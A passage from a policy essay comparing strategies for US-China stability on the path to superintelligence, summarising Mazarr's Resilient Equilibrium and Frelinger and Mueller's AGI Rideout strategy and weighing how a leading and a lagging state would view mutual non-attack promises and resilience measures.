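Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, proposes a less demanding strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents. It would preserve its ability to retaliate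 to discourage anyone from expecting an easy victory.

Mazarr asks the United States to give up the option of sabotaging China's AI, even if China seemed about to overtake it. He also wants the United States to be more open and to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others. He doesn't ask it to slow down or leave its data centres exposed. But some of his measures conflict. If a state hides and disperses its data centres to protect them, its rivals will find it harder to confirm that it isn't using them to seek dominance.

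If both sides promised not to attack, C could make its promise fairly easily because it is already ahead. D's promise would be more valuable to C but harder to believe, since D would have more reason to break it as the gap widened. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

Mazarr is more hopeful than Delaney mainly because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. In Powell's terms, no single step would shift power enough to make war worthwhile. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't currently see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If progress suddenly accelerated, though, the promises might fail when both countries needed them most.

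Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rely less on a particular forecast. They want the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. Their strategy is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

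The strategy does not aim to win the race or limit its pace. American leaders would have to stop treating first place as the overriding goal, and spend on resilience some of the money and effort that could have gone into faster progress. In return, they would keep more freedom than Patell and Guest's stronger commitments would allow, and wouldn't have to persuade China to trust them.

That freedom also makes Frelinger and Mueller's strategy less reassuring to D. The strategy would reduce the damage D could do by attacking, but D might still fear what C would do with its lead. Defences against D's new weapons could add to that fear if D thought they would weaken its ability to retaliate.

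D could respond with a similar strategy. If it could withstand C's new weapons, it would have less to fear from C's lead and less reason to strike first. C would benefit from this, but only if its leaders could tolerate a rival that was becoming harder to attack, which the American players in Cyber Surprise struggled to do.
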